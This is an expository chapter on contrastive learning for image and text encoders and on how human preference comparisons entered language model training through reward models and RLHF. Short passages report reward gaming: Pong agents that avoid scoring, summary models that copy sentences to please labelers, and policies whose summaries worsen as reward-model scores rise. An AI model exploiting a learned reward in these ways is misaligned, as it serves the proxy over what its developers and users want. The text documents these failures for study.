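The usual test was ImageNet, 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2020, a linear classifier on SimCLR's frozen features reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout. But SimCLR needed a ResNet-50 four times as wide to do this, with 375 million parameters instead of 24 million. At the standard size it reached 69.3%. The benefit was clearer when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, a standard ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses 75.5% of the time after SimCLR training, compared with 48.4% without it.

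### The colour shortcut

Chen and colleagues also tried the alterations one at a time and in pairs. With any single alteration, the network could match views almost perfectly, but its features were poor. Cropping combined with colour distortion was by far the best pair.

Chen and colleagues explain this using image histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity. Two crops of a beach photograph are both mostly sand and sky, so their histograms are similar, while a crop of a forest has a different one. The researchers plotted such histograms and found them enough to tell images apart. With cropping alone, a network can therefore find the positive by comparing colours, without learning what a beach is. Random colour changes make the histograms of the two views differ, so the network can no longer rely on this shortcut.

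The idea that networks use this shortcut was a conjecture, but the effect of stronger colour distortion fits it. Raising the distortion from one eighth of its normal strength to full strength improved SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour is a poor guide to most of ImageNet's labels, so a network trained on them has no such shortcut for the distortion to remove.

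Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, can create another shortcut when training is split across processors. It rescales features using their mean and variance over the images on each processor. If both views of an image are on the same processor, these statistics can help the model identify the pair. SimCLR avoids this by computing the statistics over all processors together.

### A queue of negatives

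SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so using more negatives requires more memory. He, Fan and colleagues at Facebook had already avoided this problem in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019). Their method, MoCo, stores the embeddings of recent batches in a queue and uses them as negatives. Each new batch replaces the oldest, so with 256 images per batch, a queue of 65,536 embeddings covers the last 256 batches.

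The encoder changes at every step, however, and embeddings from an outdated encoder are hard to compare with new ones. MoCo therefore computes the queued embeddings with a second encoder that follows the first slowly. After each step, its weights become

θ_slow ← m · θ_slow + (1 − m) · θ,

where θ stands for the weights of the first encoder and m is usually 0.999. He and colleagues tested several values of m with a queue of 4,096, or 16 batches. At m = 0.999, the slow encoder of 16 steps ago still makes up 98% of the current one, and accuracy was 59.0%. At m = 0.9 it makes up only 19%, and accuracy was 55.2%. At m = 0, with no slow encoder, training failed.

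MoCo reached 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet using the full queue and a standard ResNet-50. A second version added SimCLR's projection head and stronger image alterations, trained for longer, and reached 71.1%, higher than SimCLR with a network of the same size. Much of the progress of those years thus came from better views and a better network design, which work whether the negatives come from a queue or from the current batch.

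### Matching images with captions

OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), replaced the second view of an image with a piece of text. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N combinations of image and text, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains. One InfoNCE loss trains the model to pick the right text for each image, a second trains it to pick the right image for each text, and CLIP averages the two.

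Two crops of an image share colours and textures, but a caption shares with its image only what someone chose to write about it, so a colour histogram is of little use for matching an image to "a dog catching a frisbee". The text encoder also lets a user classify images without training a classifier. The user embeds texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the one whose embedding has the largest inner product with the image's embedding. CLIP correctly classified about 76% of ImageNet's test photographs this way, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

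InfoNCE only compares candidates with each other, so an image has to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions, but the two can still be far apart. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. *BiCLIP* (2026) reports this "modality gap" in both CLIP and its successor SigLIP.

For SigLIP, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the choice among N candidates with a separate judgement on every pair. The score of image embedding x and text embedding y is

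s = t · (x · y) + b,

where t is one divided by the temperature and b is a bias, and the model learns both. The loss is −log σ(s) for a real pair and −log σ(−s) for a wrong one. As in noise-contrastive estimation, the absolute level of the score now matters. In a batch of 16,384, each image has one right text among 16,384, so the logarithm of the odds of a match is −9.7. Zhai and colleagues started the bias at −10, which gives the model roughly these odds from the beginning. If b starts at 0, the model begins by treating every pair as about equally likely to be right or wrong, and the 268 million wrong pairs dominate the first steps. In their test, with a batch of 8,192, starting at −10 gave 63.0% on ImageNet and starting at 0 gave 61.7%.

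Because each pair has its own term in the loss, processors can work through the table of pairs block by block without storing all of it. This let Zhai and colleagues train one model with a batch of a million, far larger than in earlier experiments, though the gains from larger batches levelled off at about 32,000. The sigmoid loss did much better than CLIP's loss with batches below 16,000, and with larger batches the two were close. When the researchers removed most of the negatives in a batch, they lost little accuracy if they kept the hardest ones, but keeping the easiest did not work at all.

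### What the negatives do

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the work of the loss into two parts. For embeddings f(x) of length one, which lie on the surface of a sphere, they measure

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² over positive pairs,

uniformity = log of the average of e^(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs of images.

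Lower is better for both. The exponent 2 in the first and the factor 2 in the second are adjustable. If the network collapses, every distance is zero, so alignment is 0, the best possible value, and uniformity is log 1 = 0, the worst. If the embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, most pairs are nearly at right angles, so their squared distance is about 2 and uniformity is about −3.9.

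Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives M grows, InfoNCE minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) · average of f(x) · f(x⁺) + average over x of log [ average over y of e^(f(x) · f(y)/τ) ],

where τ is the temperature. The first term is smallest when the two views of every image have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if the data allow that. Positives thus provide alignment, and negatives provide uniformity. Training directly on the two measures, without InfoNCE, gave features that were as good or better.

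Alignment and uniformity do not guarantee useful features, though. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample in which all views of a training image are mapped to the same point, chosen at random on the sphere. Alignment is perfect, the points are evenly spread and the loss is at its minimum. But a cat is as likely to be near a lorry as near another cat, so a classifier that uses the average embedding of each class does hardly better than guessing.

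They attribute the better results of real training to views that different images share. Tight crops of two different cars, for example, may both show little more than a tyre, so an encoder gives them similar embeddings. Training also pulls each crop's embedding towards those of other views of the same car, which brings the two cars' embeddings closer. Two cars with no view in common can still be connected through a chain of other images. The theory requires such chains between all images of a class, and its guarantee becomes stronger as the chains get shorter and the positives closer. Weak alterations produce too few shared views to complete the chains, while very strong ones can make a view of a car look like a view of a pen. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, reached a compatible result by starting from training with labels.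 He replaced the average embedding of a class with the average over one image's views, which gave a loss much like InfoNCE. Alterations that brought these two averages closer tended to give more accurate classifiers.

### Temperature

InfoNCE pushes on each negative j in proportion to p_j, the probability that the model gives it of being the positive. Apart from a factor of 1/τ, a training step therefore moves the anchor's embedding in the direction

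(p₁ + … + p_K) · k⁺ − (p₁ · k₁ + … + p_K · k_K),

where k⁺ is the embedding of the positive and k₁ to k_K are those of the negatives. The temperature controls how much more the hard negatives push than the easy ones. Take one negative with a cosine of 0.7 to the anchor and another with a cosine of 0.2. The harder one pushes e^(0.5/τ) times as strongly. The table sets this ratio beside results that Chen and colleagues reported for SimCLR.

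| Temperature | Push of the harder negative relative to the easier one | Views matched correctly | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 59.1% | 58.0% |

At a temperature of 0.05, the network did best on its training task, but its features were worse than at 0.1. At 1, the loss pushed all negatives away almost equally, and the features were worse still. Giving harder negatives more weight also explains much of InfoNCE's advantage over older losses. In the same study, a triplet-style margin loss reached 50.9% accuracy, or 57.5% with FaceNet's semi-hard negatives, while InfoNCE reached 63.9% without selecting negatives.

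The weights also differ from anchor to anchor, which may be why MoCo seemed to need so many negatives. The sum p₁ + … + p_K determines how strongly an anchor moves. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and all negatives have a cosine of 0.2. With 256 negatives, an anchor whose positive is at 0.8 gets a total weight of 0.39, and one whose positive is at 0.5 gets 0.93. With 65,536 negatives, the weights are 0.99 and 1.00. A long queue therefore makes the total weights nearly equal across anchors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the total weight from the direction of the movement in *Dual Temperature Helps Contrastive Learning Without Many Negative Samples*. On the small images of CIFAR-100, 64 negatives were enough to get a good direction, and only the total weight needed a large queue. Keeping 256 negatives, they raised the temperature for the total weight alone from 0.1 to 0.5, which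 improved accuracy from 49.7% to 54.1%. Their simplified versions of MoCo, which had no queue, did better than the original.

### False negatives

InfoNCE treats every other image in the batch as different from the anchor. In a batch of 8,192 ImageNet photographs, about eight others belong to the anchor's category. Each appears as two augmented views, so about 16 of the anchor's 16,382 negatives are false negatives. Training therefore pushes the representation of one golden retriever away from those of other golden retrievers. Because these are often the most similar images in the batch, they get some of the strongest pushes, especially at a low temperature.

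False negatives seem to do little harm on data with many categories. With ten equally common categories, a tenth of negatives are false, compared with a thousandth on ImageNet. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared pairs of networks with the same initial weights, batches and alterations. One network in each pair trained in the ordinary way, and the other used labels to leave out all false negatives. Their weights drifted far apart, but the similarities they gave to pairs of images stayed close, and were closer with more categories and higher temperatures. Luthra and colleagues also proved a bound that tightens under the same conditions.

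The problem is much worse when developers search for hard negatives. In 2021, Yingqi Qu and colleagues at Baidu examined training data for a search engine in which each question had very few passages marked as correct. They found that about 70% of the unmarked passages a model ranked highly, which are the obvious hard negatives, were correct or highly relevant.

### Learning without negatives

In June 2020, Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues at DeepMind published BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"). It used no negatives, although Hadsell and colleagues had argued that a network trained only on similar pairs should collapse. BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, five points more than SimCLR.

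Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write the loss of this family of methods as

L = ‖ g(f(x₁)) − sg( f_slow(x₂) ) ‖².

Here x₁ and x₂ are two views of an image, f is the encoder, and f_slow is a copy whose weights slowly follow those of f, as in MoCo. The predictor g is a small network trained to predict the second embedding from the first. The stop-gradient, sg, means that training treats the second embedding as a fixed target and changes only f and g to match it.

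Constant outputs would still bring this loss to zero, so the formula does not rule out collapse. Grill and colleagues argued that training does not move toward collapse. When the predictor is optimal, the remaining loss is the uncertainty about the target given the first embedding. Discarding information from that embedding can only increase this uncertainty. Making the target simpler would lower the loss, but the stop-gradient prevents training from doing that directly. The argument is informal because the slow copy eventually follows the encoder.

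Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He then removed the slow copy. Their method, SimSiam, uses the same encoder on both sides and keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient. It reached 67.7% accuracy after a short training run. Without the stop-gradient, the outputs quickly became constant and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

VICReg, by Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun, guards against collapse explicitly in its loss, which has three terms. The first pulls the two views of an image together. The second penalises any coordinate of the embedding whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1, so a constant output gets the full penalty. The third penalises correlations between coordinates so that they cannot all carry the same information. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* classes VICReg as an "information maximization" method. Becker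 and Hinton's 1992 measure worked on the same principle.

DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues developed at Facebook in 2021, turns each embedding into a probability distribution over thousands of categories that have no predefined meaning. A student network learns to reproduce the distribution that a teacher network, whose weights slowly follow the student's, gives to another view of the same image. Training can collapse by assigning every image to the same category or by giving all categories equal probability. DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs to stop one category from taking over, and uses a low temperature for the teacher to keep its distributions from becoming flat. Either measure alone would encourage the collapse that the other prevents.

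Dropping negatives also weakened the colour shortcut. When Grill and colleagues trained both methods with cropping as the only augmentation, SimCLR's accuracy fell 27.6 points to 40.3%, while BYOL's fell 13.1 points to 59.4%. In SimCLR, a colour histogram is enough to distinguish a matching crop from the negatives, so once the embedding contains one, the model has little incentive to learn other features. BYOL has to predict whatever the target representation contains, so it can still benefit from learning them.

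### How different the two families are

Quentin Garrido and colleagues argued in 2022 that methods with and without negatives are nearly equivalent. The embeddings of a batch form a table with one row per image and one column per coordinate. A contrastive method penalises similar rows, which are different images with similar embeddings, while VICReg's correlation term penalises similar columns, which are coordinates that carry the same information.

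The embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) of two images form a table with one row per image and one column per coordinate. Each row's inner product with itself is 1, and the inner product between the rows is 0.8. The sum of squares, counting the 0.8 twice, is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 3.28. For the columns, the inner products are 1.64 and 0.36 with themselves and 0.48 with each other, and the corresponding sum is 2.69 + 0.13 + 2 × 0.23 = 3.28. These sums are equal for any table. If the lengths of all rows and columns are fixed, reducing the similarity between images, measured by squared inner products, therefore reduces the similarity between coordinates by the same amount.

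The two sides differ in the lengths. If both images have the embedding (1, 0), the network has collapsed, yet the columns (1, 1) and (0, 0) have an inner product of zero. A penalty on similar columns alone would not detect this collapse, so VICReg also needs its variance term. InfoNCE also differs from the simple sum of squares, so the equivalence is close but not exact. Garrido and colleagues found that better tuning and network design could close the accuracy gaps that earlier comparisons had shown between the two families.

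Training on agreement therefore needs a way to keep the outputs from all becoming the same. Negative examples do this, but so can penalties computed over the whole batch or a suitable asymmetry between two networks.

### Image and text encoders in 2025 and 2026

The leading image encoders now combine several of these ideas. SigLIP 2, which Michael Tschannen and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in February 2025, keeps the sigmoid loss on images and captions. It adds a decoder that learns to write captions, and a teacher and student like DINO's. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion images without captions or labels. Its main losses use no negatives, but a small extra term brings back repulsion between images by pushing each image's embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

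In Meta's own comparison, a linear classifier on ImageNet reached about 88% with DINOv3 and about 89% with SigLIP 2. DINOv3 did much better on ADE20K, which requires a label for every pixel of a scene. It scored about 56 out of 100, and SigLIP 2 scored about 43. SigLIP 2 learns from captions, which name the things in a picture but give little information about where their edges are.

LeJEPA, by Randall Balestriero and LeCun (November 2025), removes the predictor's special safeguards, the slow copy and the stop-gradient. Balestriero and LeCun argue that when the later tasks are unknown, the best distribution for embeddings is a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. They enforce it by projecting a batch of embeddings onto many random lines and penalising any departure from a bell curve. This also penalises collapse, because a collapsed network would produce a single spike on every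 line. LeJEPA reached about 79% on ImageNet with a large network, below DINOv3 but with far less data and a much simpler recipe.

Negatives remain standard in training for text search. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding and Google's Gemini Embedding, both from 2025, are large language models trained further with forms of InfoNCE on questions and matching passages. To reduce false negatives, Qwen3 Embedding's loss leaves out any other passage that scores more than 0.1 above the one marked correct, on the assumption that it is probably also a right answer.

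### Which tasks the features serve

An encoder that ignores every difference between two views also loses any information in those differences that later tasks need. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a given task loses. They analysed a simplified method that maximises agreement between views while keeping the encoder's output coordinates uncorrelated and equally spread. At the optimum, an encoder with r coordinates keeps the r features of the data that are most stable between views.

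For a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, B is the part of the task's signal that these features capture. It ranges from 0, where a linear classifier can learn nothing about the answer from the features, to 1, where the features determine the answer completely. The theory also gives an upper bound on the error of a classifier that compares a new image with the average embedding of each class. With B = 0.9, ten coordinates and 100 labelled examples per class, the error is at most 19%.

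Luthra and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, using encoders trained with VICReg, Barlow Twins (a similar method) and I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. With a moderate number of coordinates, some attributes came close to B = 1, but the average stayed well below it. They also identified the stable features using only unlabelled pairs of views. For encoders trained on ImageNet, B in these features was typically within 0.05 of its value in the full embedding. The exact results hold for an ideal optimum and balanced two-way tasks, so real encoders may not match them exactly.

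Their example is a face encoder trained on views with altered colours, which may preserve whether a person is smiling but lose the colour of their hair. The colour changes that kept SimCLR from relying on colour as a shortcut would therefore be a mistake when training an encoder to find photographs of people with red hair.

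## Human comparisons enter language model training, 2017 to 2022

Preference learning draws on older work than embedding training does. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone sought a way to place items on a scale when people can only say which of two has more of some quality. He supposed that the impression each item makes varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around a fixed average, and that people choose the item that makes the stronger impression at the time. The closer two items' averages are, the more evenly people's choices divide between them, so the proportion choosing each item can be used to estimate the distance between the averages.

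### From choices to scores

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is easier to calculate with. It gives each item i a positive strength w_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

The odds of a win are then the ratio of the two strengths. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A has to beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, so real choices can contradict the model. To turn strengths into scores, write w_i = e^(r_i) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i):

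P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j).

The probability that one option is chosen over another is modeled as the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice is therefore the simplest comparison loss, with the winner as the positive example and the loser as the negative example.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

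P(A, then B, then C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)).

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. The first factor is the probability that InfoNCE computes when A is the positive and B and C are the negatives.

As with the earlier losses, adding a constant to every score does not change the loss. When people compare answers to the same prompt x, the constant can also differ between prompts, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) predict the same choices for any function c. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Doubling every score, however, would change the predictions, for example from a 73% preference to an 88% one.

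Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways in which real preferences violate these assumptions. Preferences can run in a circle, for instance if people choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce that. People also differ, and pairwise choices can hide how. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so the model gives all three answers the same score. It would do the same for a second group split between A, C, B and B, C, A, although B is the favourite of half the second group and of nobody in the first. Only rankings of all three answers would show this difference.

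### Seven hundred comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a programmer usually has to write the formula for the reward. This is hard for a task like a backflip, which people can recognise more easily than they can define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from human comparisons instead. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or skipped the pair. A network predicted a reward for every moment, and the sum of the rewards over a clip was the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry model. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplied new clips to compare.

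With 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed in seven Atari games, where agents were trained with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback played better than agents trained on the true reward with the same type of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

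Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. They assumed that 10% of answers were random. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a single mistaken answer adds at most 3.0 to the loss.

The reward network needed comparisons of new clips as the agent's behavior changed. In one test, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of people, and all the clips came from the start of training. Some agents then learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the goal because it was trained only on early play.

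### From robots to summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. People read a prompt with four possible continuations and picked the best. The loss for the reward model was

L = −log [ e^(r(x, y_b)) / (e^(r(x, y₀)) + … + e^(r(x, y₃))) ],

where y_b is the continuation they picked. This is InfoNCE with the prompt as the anchor, one positive and three negatives. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

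The method worked less well for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues call the models trained on 60,000 human choices "smart copiers" because they mostly copied whole sentences from the text. The labelers liked this, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and they could check for it quickly. They preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The reward model had learned the labelers' choices, which did not quite match what the researchers wanted. In two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of the four-way choices, but with the hired labelers on only 38% and 46% (guessing would give 25%).

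Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their labelers and raised this agreement to 77% on two-way choices. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward model with the pairwise logistic loss. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Part of the gain came from length, and adjusting for it lowered the preference for the models trained on feedback by about 5 points. The reward model was also biased towards long summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

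### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same recipe for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows general instructions. It became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Labelers write good responses to prompts, and the developers fine-tune the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this.
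2. The model produces several responses to each of another set of prompts, here 33,000. Labelers rank the responses, and the developers train a reward model on the rankings.
3. The language model, now the policy, writes responses to further prompts, here 31,000. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In the second stage, each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

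L = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ).

At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this overfitting. It also took less computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

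The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. It doesn't maximise the reward model's score alone. From that score it subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model, here the model from the first stage:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

If a response scores 2.0, β is 0.1 and the policy makes the response 20 times as probable as the reference model does, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, and the reward is 1.7. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of penalties and found that summaries improved when the policy moved a little way from the reference model. When it moved further, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse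 as their scores rose.

Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. In tasks where a response should use only the information supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Some of the improvement came from the first training stage, imitation. A better measure of what the human rankings added is the comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation alone, in which labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time.

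The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so no reward model could predict all their choices perfectly. In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a group they had not trained on with 69.6% accuracy. The learned preferences thus carried over to other labelers, but all of the labelers were contractors hired by OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of a particular group, not with human values in general.

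### The same loss from another source

The reward model's loss has the same formula as the loss in the two-photograph example, with the prompt as the anchor, the chosen response as the positive, the rejected response as the negative, and the reward as the score. But Christiano and colleagues took the formula from Bradley and Terry, and compared it with the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to research on ranking search results, where Burges had used the same loss.

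Whether a response is a positive or a negative depends on the response it is paired with, whereas a photograph of the owner's brother is a negative for her photograph whatever else is in the batch. A response that ranks second out of four, for example, is the positive in two pairs and the negative in one. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so the reward model can't use topic to distinguish them, just as the speech model couldn't use the voice when its negatives came from the same speaker. Rejected responses are therefore often hard negatives without anyone searching for them.

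### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

The robotics experiments relied on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores the situation at the start and end of each clip. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so the first clip has the larger sum, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

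Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If V(s) is the most reward an agent can still expect from state s, the regret of a clip without chance events is

regret = V(start) − [ sum of rewards + V(end) ],

and the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁). Suppose a robot is five steps from the exit of a maze and each step costs one point, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, which leaves V(end) at −3 and makes the regret −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another it takes two steps away, which leaves V(end) at −7 and makes the regret 4. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices favour the clip in which the robot heads for the exit.

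Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour. Comparisons generated by summed rewards don't guarantee this. For example, adding two points to the reward for every step in the maze doesn't change the difference between clips of equal length, so comparing them can't reveal the change. But each step now earns a point, so the best strategy is never to leave. In experiments with people in a simple grid world, the regret model predicted choices better and led to better behaviour. However, it assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

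The objection is weaker for language models. The two models of human preference agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, at least when the conversation ends with the answer. The models differ again when people compare unfinished answers or single steps of a longer task. A later method, Contrastive Preference Learning, is based on the regret model.

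### Lowering the probability of bad text

While RLHF was taking shape, other researchers tried to train language models to avoid bad text without using a reward model. Models of the time often repeated themselves, and one continued a story about a failing aircraft with "We're going to crash" again and again. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured this repetition in a model trained on Wikipedia. When the model always chose the most probable next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

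Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for unwanted tokens to the usual loss:

L = −log p(x_t) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c)).

Here x_t is the correct next token, p is the model's probability given the text so far, the sum runs over a set of negative tokens c, and α is the weight of the penalty. The penalty shrinks as a negative token becomes less likely. Before weighting, it is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01.

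The simplest version treats every earlier word in the text as a negative unless it is the correct next word. This reduced the repeats to 28%, but the rule is crude because ordinary prose also repeats words such as "the". In a further version, the model wrote its own continuations and was penalized only for words in a repeated phrase. Another 1,500 training updates with both versions combined reduced the repeats to 6%, or 1.3% with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one.

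When both models used beam search, people preferred the retrained model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons. Random sampling also reduces repetition and requires no retraining. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model's text to the original model's randomly sampled text in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, while a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

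The penalty depends only on the bad token's own probability and never compares it with the correct token. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, criticise it for this and point out that it can raise the probability of unrelated tokens. They added a direct comparison to ordinary training:

L = log( 1 + Σ e^(s(c) − s(x_t)) ),

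where s is the model's raw score for a token and the negatives c are the last 60 tokens before it. This is InfoNCE. Ordinary next-token training has the same form with the whole vocabulary as negatives, so it spreads its push over thousands of tokens that were never likely to appear.

In tests with GPT-2, 51% of four-token sequences were repeats after ordinary training, 14% after unlikelihood training and 0.8% with the new loss. The rate in human text was 1.1%, so the new loss may reduce repetition too much. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose from 26 to 64 on passages of 50 tokens but hardly changed on longer ones.

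### Ranking whole answers

The remaining methods compare complete texts, using the language model's own probability as the score. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) first tested whether this probability tracks quality. They had one model, BART, write several summaries, then picked the best and worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better one a higher probability only 55% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, for summaries from their best models, probability under the imitation-trained model predicted human judges' preferences no better than chance.

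BRIO trains the model to put its probabilities in the right order. Sort the candidate summaries from best to worst by ROUGE, and let f(S) be the log-probability of summary S, adjusted for length. The loss is

L = Σ max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + λ · (j − i)), summed over all pairs in which i ranks above j.

The margin grows with the distance in rank. If three summaries have f values of −1.00, −1.05 and −1.30, and λ is 0.1, the top two should differ by at least 0.1 but differ by only 0.05, so this pair adds 0.05 to the loss. The second and third differ by 0.25, which exceeds their margin of 0.1, and the first and third differ by 0.30, which exceeds their margin of 0.2, so these pairs add nothing.

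Liu and colleagues call this loss contrastive and cite the margin loss of Hadsell and colleagues, so in this case the idea did come from representation learning. After training, the model ranked the better summary higher 80% of the time. But a model trained on this loss alone could no longer write summaries, only choose among those of another model, because the loss only affects how the model ranks complete texts and doesn't keep the individual words sensible. Adding the ordinary imitation loss solved this, and the ROUGE score on news articles rose from 44.3 to 47.8. A later variant, *BRIDO* (2025), aims to reduce invented content by ranking summaries partly by their similarity to the other candidates.

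Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, developed a similar method called SLiC. They measured quality by the similarity of the model's internal representations of a candidate and a human-written text, and they compared several losses. A simple pairwise one did best:

L = max(0, β − log p(y⁺) + log p(y⁻)).

Here β is a fixed margin. SLiC's loss raised the average ROUGE score by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for BRIO's loss. Adding an imitation term or a KL penalty helped a little, but SLiC also worked without either.

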